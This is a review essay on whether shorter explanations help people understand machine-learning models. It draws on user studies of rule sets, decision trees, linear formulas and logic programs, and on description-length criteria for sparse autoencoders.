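*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats for a model that sorts cases into classes: decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in one inequality. The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, according to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables, and afterwards voted them the easiest to use.

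The tables were of the single-hit kind, in which every case matches exactly one entry. Such a table can be much longer than the equivalent rules. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a high income, and also to homeowners without debts. Two rules with three conditions between them cover this, but a single-hit table needs four rows and nine conditions:

| Income | Homeowner | Debts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
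| High | – | – | Lend |
| Low | Yes | No | Lend |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Low | No | – | Refuse |

To reject an applicant using the rules, a reader has to check that neither rule applies, but with the table they only have to read one row. The students may have done better with tables because of this layout, so their results aren't evidence that shortness itself helps.

Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about classification trees. A reader starts at the top of the tree, checks one feature at each branching point, and follows the branches down to a leaf, which gives the class. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and 2 to 4 branches at each branching point. The depth of the deepest leaf a person needed to reach to answer the question influenced comprehension most, more than the number of leaves or branches.

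Trees of the same size can differ greatly in depth. A tree with eight leaves and two branches at each split always has 15 nodes. If it is balanced, every leaf is three steps down. If it splits off one leaf at a time, the leaves are between one and seven steps down. The lopsided tree is quicker to use if half the remaining cases leave at each step, because a reader then needs about two steps on average instead of three. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose a weighted sum of the leaves' depths to measure comprehensibility. A node count gives both trees the same score, and it can't explain why one question about a tree is harder than another about the same tree.

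### Shorter because it leaves things out

Designers of recommendation systems often keep explanations to a sentence. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how this simplification affects people's understanding of a music recommender. They varied two aspects of the explanations' faithfulness, soundness (how true the contents are of the system) and completeness (how much of the system they cover).

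The recommender chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, less sound ones showed a single tree that approximated them, and the least sound gave only one musical feature, such as danceability. More complete explanations showed more of the listeners with similar tastes that the system relied on. They also showed how certain the system was, and the most complete ones included a flow chart of the whole process.

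Seventeen people without a background in computer science each received explanations with one of four combinations of soundness and completeness. They listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had picked each one. The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a 0–10 scale. People with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores. Most people who received the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete also scored near the bottom. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the complete version with only one musical feature.

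Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The scoring also favoured the fuller explanations, because someone who never saw the flow chart could hardly describe the process it showed. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to shorten an explanation by cutting its content, which is different from compressing it.

Readers may cope better with detail if they can choose when to see it. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in more than people who got a summary, and reported about the same mental load. People who saw all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who got a summary. Both detailed versions offered the same amount of detail, so the difference came from how it was presented. Participants found the summaries more comfortable.

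### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough experiments on rule sets, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote the rules by hand, in a form that learning algorithms also produce. Each rule set described what an alien likes to eat in various situations, or which drugs suit its symptoms. One rule, for example, might be that the alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is grumpy on a rainy day. Because the aliens were fictional and every question concerned a new one, people had to rely on the rules in front of them. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods or drugs in each class.

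People did three tasks, each with three facts about the alien:

- In the simulation task, they chose a meal or treatment that the rules allowed.
- In the checking task, they judged whether a suggested meal or treatment fitted the rules.
- In the counterfactual task, they judged whether the answer would change if one of the facts changed.

The researchers ran three experiments, each with a recipe version and a medical version. For each of the six versions, they recruited 150 people online and kept only those who passed a set of practice questions, between 52 and 70 people.

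The first experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). The second varied the number of concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether they had names. A concept is a group of conditions that occurs more than once. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, gives an example in which a separate line defines "checking the news or coughing" as "windy", and later lines use only "windy". In the unnamed version, the full phrase appears every time. The third experiment varied how often each condition appeared, from two to five times, in rule sets of six lines.

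The table shows how each change affected the time people took to give a correct answer, averaged over the three tasks.

| Change to the rule set | Medical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts left unnamed | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
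| One more appearance of each condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds. Adding concepts and leaving them unnamed each had a statistically significant effect in both versions. Repeating conditions did not have a significant effect in either version.

Lage and colleagues write that the effect of extra lines was significant only for recipes, but in their results table it is significant only for the medical version, with a p-value of 0.00001 against 0.003 for recipes. (Correcting for all 66 tests in the study lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0008.) Several other results differ between the text and the tables in the same way, so the two versions are probably swapped in one of them. The estimates for the two versions are so similar that this hardly matters here.

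None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions, so harder rule sets mostly made people slower. People also rated rule sets with more lines or more concepts as harder to use. The participants who found longer mushroom rules more plausible had no task to perform, which may explain the different result. But Lage and colleagues caution that online workers may dislike whatever slows them down, because they earn more by finishing sooner.

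The effect of an extra line also depends on the details of the experiment. Narayanan and colleagues, who used only the checking task, found that each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later study. In their medical version, accuracy fell with more lines but rose with more concepts. They suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully.

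People could skip lines that didn't mention the facts they had, but the researchers designed the questions so that nobody could answer without using every concept. The results therefore don't show that a concept inherently adds six times as much time as a line. The six-second figure also averages over named and unnamed concepts, so it isn't the time that a named concept adds. A ten-line rule set describes an alien with more complicated tastes than a two-line set does, so the first experiment compares descriptions of different systems, not rival descriptions of the same one.

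### Does a name make the rules shorter?

The comparison between named and unnamed concepts is closer to a fair test, because both versions describe the same alien equally well. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the researchers gave a repeated phrase a name. Naming is a standard way to shorten a text, but the named version is not necessarily shorter, so the delay may not be evidence against compression.

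Here are two versions of a small rule set, with the outputs cut to one food each:

| Named | Unnamed |
|---|---|
| coughing or checking the news → windy | |
| windy and weekend → fruit | (coughing or checking the news) and weekend → fruit |
| windy and snowing → grains | (coughing or checking the news) and snowing → grains |

If each condition, name and food counts as one symbol, the named version has nine symbols and the unnamed version has eight. The name saves one symbol in each of the two lines that use it, but its definition adds three.

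In general, suppose a concept consists of k conditions and the rules use it r times. Without a name, it takes k × r symbols. With a name, it takes k symbols for the conditions in the definition, one for the name being defined, and one for each use. The named version is shorter when

k × r > k + 1 + r,

which is the same as (k − 1)(r − 1) > 2. A concept with two conditions therefore needs four uses before its name pays for itself. One with three conditions needs three uses, and one with four or more needs two.

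Lage and colleagues used each named concept twice. By this count, naming a concept with two conditions made the rules slightly longer, and naming one with three left their length unchanged. The coding language can change which version is shorter, even in an example of three short lines. If "and", "or" and the arrows count too, the example has 15 symbols with the name and 14 without it. If the brackets also count, the version without the name has 18, and two uses are enough for the name to shorten the rules.

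The experiment hardly tests whether compression helps, because the names shortened the rules very little. It does show that people can take considerably longer to use one rule set than another that is equally faithful and nearly the same length. A difference of one to three symbols per concept is unlikely to explain a delay of 8 to 13 seconds.

Part of the delay may come from the extra lines. The rule sets with named concepts had three more lines on average, which would account for about three seconds at one second per line. In the earlier study, where each line added more time, three extra lines would account for 10 or 11 seconds of the 12-to-15-second delay. Lage and colleagues also suggest that people had to read both the definition and the rule that used it when a concept was named, but could otherwise find the answer in one long line. They wonder whether highlighting the relevant conditions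 would remove the difference.

The experiment's conditions were also unfavourable to names. The link between coughing and "windy" is arbitrary, and each question introduced a new alien with new rules, so people had to learn definitions they could not use again in later questions. A doctor reading rules about "fever" already knows the word and will meet it again in thousands of other rules. For that reader, the definition adds no length to the explanation, and the name is useful from the first time it appears.

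### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a cleaner test of length, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants saw New York apartments and a model's predictions of their selling prices. The model was a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used those two and six more, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only the predictions.

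All participants saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each, whichever model they had. The longer formula was the shorter one with six terms added. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so the extra terms made the explanation longer without changing the rounded price.

After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The table shows how far off their guesses were on average in the first experiment, in which 998 people had a model.

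| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Formula hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

When people could see the formula, their errors were twice as large with eight features as with two. A second experiment scaled the prices down to match the US median, and the errors were again about twice as large, at $26,000 with eight features and $12,000 with two. This is good evidence that shorter description length predicts understanding in a simulation task, since the two formulas were equally faithful and the researchers fixed their lengths in advance. It doesn't show that length itself caused the difference, because each additional term also requires another multiplication and another number to keep in mind.

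In the second row of the table, people who could see all eight terms did somewhat worse than people who saw no formula. The formula was enough to calculate the price exactly, but people apparently did better by estimating from past predictions than by trying to use it.

Being better at simulating the model did not help people use it better. After seeing the model's prediction, people gave their own estimate of the price. Their estimates for ordinary apartments would have been more accurate if they had followed the model. People with the short visible formula departed from its predictions by $155,000 on average, about the same as the $151,000 for people with the eight-feature model and no formula. The first group's estimates were also no more accurate than the second's.

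Seeing the formula could even make it harder to notice mistakes. One test apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and because both formulas added $350,000 per bathroom, they priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated the price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it disappeared when people saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, people can understand an explanation well enough to predict what the system will do and still miss its errors.

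### Simplified maps of a robot's goals

None of these experiments measured length in bits, but Sanneman, Tucker and Shah did in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), for explanations of reward functions. A reward function assigns a value to each situation an artificial agent can be in, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In their main example, each square of a five-by-five grid has a reward between −1 and 1. An explanation is a coloured map that merges the squares into one to eight regions and gives each region a single value.

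The researchers measured each map's complexity and distortion. Complexity is the number of bits that a region reveals about which square one is in. A map with a single region has a complexity of zero, while maps with two or four regions of equal size have complexities of one and two bits. Distortion is the average squared error of the best prediction of each square's reward from its region. It plays much the same role as L(D|H) in MDL.

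Maps of equal complexity can have very different distortion. For example, four squares might have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, and a map that divides them into two pairs has a complexity of one bit. If it pairs the first two and the last two, the regions have averages of 0.9 and −0.9, every prediction is off by 0.1, and the distortion is 0.01. If it pairs 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8, both averages are zero and the distortion is 0.82. Sanneman and colleagues used the same idea to vary complexity and distortion separately. They made some maps that grouped squares by reward and others that grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column, and kept the reward function and the questions the same.

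The analysis covered answers from 45 people who did the grid task and 45 others who did a similar task with colours. To test their understanding, participants ranked features by their value to the agent and chose the best path they could. They also rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire.

| Reward function | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and path | Complexity and workload |
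|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid with smoothly varying rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 |
| Colours with smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | Not reliable | 0.24 |
| Colours with abruptly varying rewards | −0.40 | Not reliable | 0.18 |

The figures are rank correlations. Only the first of the four workload correlations is reliable on its own. But when the researchers combined both reward functions in each task and allowed for differences between people, workload rose reliably with complexity. On the grids, each extra bit added about 34 points to a workload score that started at about 80.

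People thus found maps with more bits more demanding, but the accuracy of the maps predicted how well people understood them. This second result is partly inevitable, because even a perfect reader can't rank squares that the map has merged. Although the researchers varied complexity and distortion separately, they compared complexity only with workload and distortion only with understanding. Their correlations therefore don't show whether people would understand the simpler of two equally accurate maps better. When a map groups squares by reward, adding regions makes it more accurate, so a longer explanation should improve understanding but require more effort.

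The layout of the task also mattered. On the grids, people planned their paths directly on the coloured squares of the map. In the colour task, they first had to work out each colour's value from one chart and then apply it to a separate grid, and the accuracy of the map no longer reliably predicted how good their paths were. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the extra step was one reason, along with lucky guesses by people whose maps were uninformative.

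## Short programs that are hard to carry out, 2016–2021

The extra step in the colour task added to the mental steps and memory a person needs to apply the explanation to a case. Even a very short explanation can be hard to apply, as two definitions of "even number" show. The first is recursive, meaning it refers to itself.

| | Recursive definition | Definition by last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0 is even. n is even if n − 2 is even. | n is even if its last digit is 0, with four more rules for 2, 4, 6 and 8. |
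| Symbols | 8 | 25 |
| Steps to test 38 | 19 subtractions | One look at the last digit, up to five comparisons |
| Steps to test 1,000 | 500 subtractions | The same as for 38 |

Each mention of a relation, operation, variable or number counts as one symbol. By this count, the recursive definition is a third as long as the other, but it is impractical to use on large numbers.

Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, thought that people can understand a program only if it falls within a "human window". *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) recounts that he based this window on the brain's limits on both storage and computation. A learning system that minimises only the length of its programs does not account for the limit on computation. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human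 teaching* that such a system will pick the shorter of two sorting programs even if it is slower.

People who carry out a program in their heads also have to remember its intermediate results. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) attributes common difficulties in this task to failures of working memory and cites evidence that students who can correctly trace a program do better on questions about what it does.

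### Grandparents and ancestors

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues proposed measuring how well people understand a program with a test modelled on school reading tests. People study the program briefly, then use it to classify new cases without looking at it again. Their average accuracy is the program's comprehensibility for that group.

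Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, applied this idea to family relations. Their 78 participants were cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. The students saw a family tree and the rules for a relation that had no name except p. They then answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. (The program appeared again alongside the first question, so the test was easier than the definition requires.)

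One way to define "grandparent" uses four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. The first is

p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y).

A shorter way adds an intermediate predicate, a relation that the program defines for its own use. Here p1 means "parent":

p(X,Y) if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)

p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)

p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y).

Muggleton and colleagues measure length by counting mentions of relations and variables. By that count, the four rules have 36 symbols and the version with p1 has 21. The table lists the lengths for all four relations and the average scores across all versions.

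| Relation | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 | Average score out of 7 | Students who identified the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 | 32 |

Students did best on "great-grandparent", which has by far the longest program without p1, and worst on "ancestor". The ancestor program is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. To find out whether Jake is an ancestor of Bob, a reader has to search the tree below Jake's two children, John and Alice. A reader who starts with John goes through four of his descendants without finding Bob, then has to remember to go back and try Alice. A great-grandparent question also takes some searching, but the reader knows that the search ends after three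 steps.

Everyone did the four relations in the order shown, so practice could also explain the rise in scores over the first three. In a preprint of the paper, Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or loss of motivation could explain the drop at the end.

Comparing two versions of the same relation avoids this problem and fairly tests the claim about description length, because both versions are equally faithful. Adding p1 cuts the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length, but it raised scores in only one of the four combinations of names and instructions. That increase was about 1.6 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). One reason may be that scores were already close to the maximum. Another may be that the long version lists every combination of three fathers and mothers, a pattern that readers can notice and shorten without help.

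The names of the basic relations mattered too, although they don't affect the symbol count. Some students saw "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2". Average scores were higher with the familiar words for all four relations, but the difference was statistically reliable only for "grandfather", where it was about 1.5 points. In the experiments with rule sets, by contrast, names with arbitrary meanings had slowed people down.

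Students who correctly named the relation p, for example as "grandparent", scored between 1.0 and 2.7 points higher than those who gave a wrong name. Recognising the relation could reduce the work, because the reader can then answer from the family tree without going through the rules. But as Muggleton and colleagues point out, students who were better at working through the rules may also have been better at naming the result. Asking students to name the relation before they answered the questions did not generally help. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, about a third made notes, and some of the notes show that students had named the relations first without being told to.

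### Finding a rule and using it

The second experiment tested a standard Michie set in 1988. An "ultra-strong" learning system must teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Two known reactions replaced "father" and "mother", and people had to work out which pairs of substances were linked by an "exothermic" chain of reactions. A learning system called Metagol had found the four rules from examples.

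Of the 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the rules from the examples. Thirteen of them wrote down an answer, and only one was correct. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test questions, then 5.24 on a second set after seeing Metagol's rules. The 21 students who received the rules without first looking for them averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from 5.24. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still cites this experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

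The size of the gain should be interpreted with some caution. Guessing every answer would give an average of about 3, so the students who scored 1.76 had probably often chosen "don't know". Even so, almost nobody could find the rule, but most could use it reasonably well once they had it.

This result strengthens the doubt about using concept-learning experiments as evidence about explanations. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their length, so a long rule may be hard to find because there are so many to search through, a difficulty that disappears once someone states the rule. The chemistry experiment used only one relation, so it can't show whether longer rules are also harder to apply. To find out, researchers would have to give people many rules of different lengths and test how well they apply each one.

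### A game with a shortcut

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues asked whether an explanation could also make people worse at a task. They measured its effect as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who learned only from examples. They called an explanation harmful if this difference was negative.

Their task was the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect of explanations. The researchers thought this was partly because many people already played well.

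The explanations came from MIPlain, a program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses. Its rules refer to pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain's rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent then can't win immediately and can block only one of the pairs.

An earlier program, MIGO, learned the same strategy without pairs. Its rule is to make a move after which your opponent can't win immediately and you can win whatever they do. This rule is only slightly longer than MIPlain's, with 20 symbols to MIPlain's 18, counting relations, variables, marks, numbers and "not", but leaving out the definitions of a pair and an immediate win. But if your move leaves four empty squares, with MIGO's rule you may have to imagine four replies and three further moves after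 each, or 16 positions in all. With MIPlain's, you look along at most eight lines on one board.

Everyone learned the rules of the game and what a pair is. They then chose moves in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. Next they practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, then chose moves in 15 more. During practice, half also saw text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why one move was right and the other wrong. The researchers recruited 90 people online and compared two groups of 29 whose first scores were close to the average.

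Explanations made no reliable difference in the one-move positions. In the two-move positions, people with explanations did better than people without them (p = 0.028). In the three-move positions, the two groups started out equal, but the group with explanations got worse after seeing them (p = 0.005).

Another sample of 30 people from the same pool also had to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. In two-move positions, people with explanations had been right on 51% of the moves they described, compared with 42% for those without. In three-move positions, the figures were 48% and 52%. These percentages are probably lower than people's overall accuracy, because the researchers picked wrong and hesitant moves first when choosing which ones people would describe.

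### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which has two bounds. The first limits how many possible programs a learner can search through. If each rule follows one of m templates, has at most j conditions and draws on p relations, the number of programs with n rules is

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

The game has four templates, two relations and at most two conditions per rule, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. If the program needed is too large for people to find by searching, the theory predicts that explaining it will do harm.

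Taking logarithms turns this bound into a limit on description length. Specifying one of 32 rules takes five bits, so a limit of two rules is 10 bits and a limit of four rules is 20 bits. A program with seven rules takes 35 bits.

The second bound concerns the work of carrying out a program, which Ai and colleagues measure by adding up the symbols in every expression that someone would have to evaluate along the way. In their example, finding one legal move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question, which includes the whole board; 21 for the answer, which includes the board before and after the move; and 1 for the successful end of the search. An explanation should bring no benefit unless it takes less work to carry out than a solution that relies on as little background knowledge as possible, which in this game is MIGO's.

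| Moves needed to win | Rules in MIPlain's program | Cheaper to carry out than MIGO's? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | No | No reliable difference |
| Two | 2 | Yes | Better than learning alone |
| Three | 7 | Yes | Worse than learning alone |

The two-move program is the only one inside both bounds, and it is the only one that helped.

It is less clear why a limit on search should apply to people who already have an explanation. In the chemistry experiment, seeing the rules removed the need to search for them. But the explanations in the Island Game were about particular positions, so people still had to discover a general strategy from them. The harm may therefore not extend to readers who are given the complete rule.

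### Length and execution cost were not separated

The evidence for the window comes mainly from one game, with three kinds of position and one program for each. From one kind to the next, the program's length, the work needed to execute it and the difficulty of the position all change together. The only other sample that played the Island Game had nine students in the main comparison, two of whom received no explanations, and showed no reliable effect.

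The researchers calculated that the three-move program takes less effort to carry out than MIGO's, so under their theory the harm must come from its length. The harmful explanation is therefore not evidence that the effort of carrying out a program does harm. The only evidence that this effort matters comes from the one-move positions, where explanations failed to help, but that could be because there is little to explain about completing a line.

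Ai and colleagues also based the limit on length partly on the results it is supposed to explain. They set it at two rules for the online participants and four for the students, according to how much of the three-move strategy people could describe after playing. A limit fixed in advance, or taken from a different game, would have tested the prediction more strictly.

Nobody in the experiment saw an explanation based on MIGO's rule. A better test would show one group an explanation of the two-move win based on that rule and another group one based on MIPlain's. The rules are nearly the same length and lead to the same moves, so a difference in performance would be hard to attribute to length.

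Later studies by members of the same group have added little direct evidence. In the 2022 study, researchers taught people to merge two sorted piles of fruit and to sort a single pile, and analysed the results from 79 of them. They predicted that explaining the merging rule would not help people merge, because carrying it out took no less work than the basic solution, and it didn't help. But people who learned merging before sorting became better at sorting than those who learned the same material in the reverse order.

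Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, compared short explanations by experts with longer ones by language models. They taught 144 people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. Overall, neither kind of explanation made people reliably better than learning without one, either with circuits or in two related tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those given short explanations did better with circuits than both other groups, and those given longer explanations did no better than those given none. Language models acting as judges had rated explanations of the longer kind above the compact templates from earlier studies. The short and long explanations differed in content and author as well as length.

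## Description length as a target for explaining neural networks, 2023–2026

Unlike the family-tree programs, a neural network doesn't come with rules that a reader could study. A language model turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. To explain the model, researchers first have to break these numbers into parts that a person could understand. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and some researchers have proposed using description length to choose between SAEs.

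### Rewriting activity as a few features

Single neurons are hard to explain because they often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in. The network would do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

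An SAE tries to recover those features. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder contains a dictionary with one direction for each feature. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying the direction of each active feature by its entry in z and adding up the results. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, S(z) is a penalty for activity in z, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A person or a language model can then look at the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it.

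Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained with a sparsity penalty because training needs a score that a computer can calculate and improve in small steps. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out that human ratings don't meet this requirement and are often slow to collect. Researchers therefore use the number of active features, L₀, as a stand-in for interpretability. But an SAE can reduce L₀ to one by giving every activation its own dictionary entry, which explains nothing, so Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed minimising description length instead.

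### Counting the bits

They treat an SAE as a way to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a list z for each activation, and the friend rebuilds the activations to within an agreed error. The cost of the decoder is fixed, while the cost of the lists grows with the amount of data, so for large datasets they count only the lists. If a dictionary has D features and each active feature's strength takes B bits, the description length per activation is at most about

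L₀ × (B + log₂ D).

The second term in the brackets is the number of bits needed to say which feature is active. As an example, they compare an SAE for the eighth layer of the language model GPT-2 with two extremes. One sends the raw activation, and the other has a separate dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257.

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
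|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation of 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry for each possible text | 1 × (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257) | 2,006 |

The paper gives the length of the last code as 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, but the formula requires 7 + 1,999, or 2,006. With this correction, the code is only 43% longer than the SAE's, instead of ten times as long, and is now shorter than the raw activation. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, so the conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin.

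Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing. Allowing this loss could account for most of the saving over raw activity. According to a standard result in information theory, an ideal code could send 768 numbers with 7% of their variance missing in at most 384 × log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits. The SAE's 1,405 bits are also an upper bound, since about 300 of them record the order in which the sender lists the active features, which carries no information.

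Leaving out the decoder makes sense for a computer that sends billions of activations, but less so for a human reader. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. At seven bits each, they take as much space as the codes for about 96,000 tokens. A reader also has to learn what a feature means before its number is useful, and in the experiments with rule sets each new concept slowed people down by several seconds. The formula uses 14.6 bits to name a feature, whether it stands for the letter P or for something nobody can describe.

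### Fewer active features, fewer bits, purer concepts

The dictionary with the fewest active features may not be the one that needs the fewest bits. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn one feature for A and one for B, or it can learn three features: "only A", "only B" and "both". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. If each feature is either on or off, the description length is the sum of the features' entropies, calculated with the formula Pape and colleagues used for a learner's uncertainty.

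| A and B present together | Two features: average active | Two features: bits | Three features: average active | Three features: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| In 9% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Three features always give a lower L₀, so training an SAE only for sparsity favours them. They shorten the description only when A and B occur together often enough, here in more than about 2.5% of inputs, whereas chance alone would give 1%. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this an advantage of description length, because SAEs with large dictionaries tend to split features needlessly, for example into dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

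The second row shows that a shorter code can also have less pure features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, score a feature by how far its direction is from the nearest single concept. A feature that matches one concept scores 0, and one that points halfway between two unrelated concepts, as "both" does here, scores 0.5. They prove that requiring purer features never reduces the number of active features needed for a given accuracy. In their simplified model, whenever the best SAE mixes concepts, an SAE with only pure features needs more active features to be as accurate. How many more depends on how often concepts occur together.

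Their score doesn't settle whether mixed features are harder for people to understand. It treats a feature for thunder and lightning together the same as a feature for legal language together with the digit 7. People should find the first easy to understand because English has the word "storm", but the second would puzzle them even if legal language and the digit often appeared together in the training data.

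In some cases, description length also seems closer to a reader's point of view than sparsity does. Every bird is an animal, so a code can first send whether something is an animal and then, only if it is, whether it is a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "other animal", although more features are active at once. Field guides are organised in much the same way. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal SAE feature never turns on only while another is active, so ordinary SAEs that reach their training objective's optimum don't learn this arrangement. A missing "bird" feature under "animal" may therefore reflect the SAE's objective and not the network it is meant to explain.

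### Understanding features one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't think a short code is enough, because a more complicated decoder might compress activations further, but the meaning of each feature could then depend on which others were active. With 25,000 features there are 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn. They therefore also require independent additivity, which means the explanation of several features together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. In their example, someone who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" also understands "the big blue bouncy ball".

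An ordinary SAE meets this requirement when it rebuilds an activation, because its decoder only adds up directions. But the network's later layers do more than add, so the effects of features on its behaviour may not add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this by keeping or removing sets of features and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, adding up the separate effects worked better for SAE features than for rotated versions of the same directions. In all 18, however, allowing for interactions between pairs of features improved predictions of how new sets would rank. Someone who understands each feature separately will therefore understand much, but not all, of their joint effect.

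### Strokes of a handwritten digit

To see what the shortest code looks like, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They chose SAEs with the same reconstruction error, rounded each active feature's strength to about five bits, and compared description lengths. The features fell into three groups:

- With a small dictionary and many active features, the code was long because it had to record so many strengths. The features looked like small fragments of digits, or like diffuse patterns across the image.
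- With a very large dictionary and few active features, the code was long because naming each feature took more bits. The features looked almost like whole digits from the collection.
- At the minimum, in between, the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

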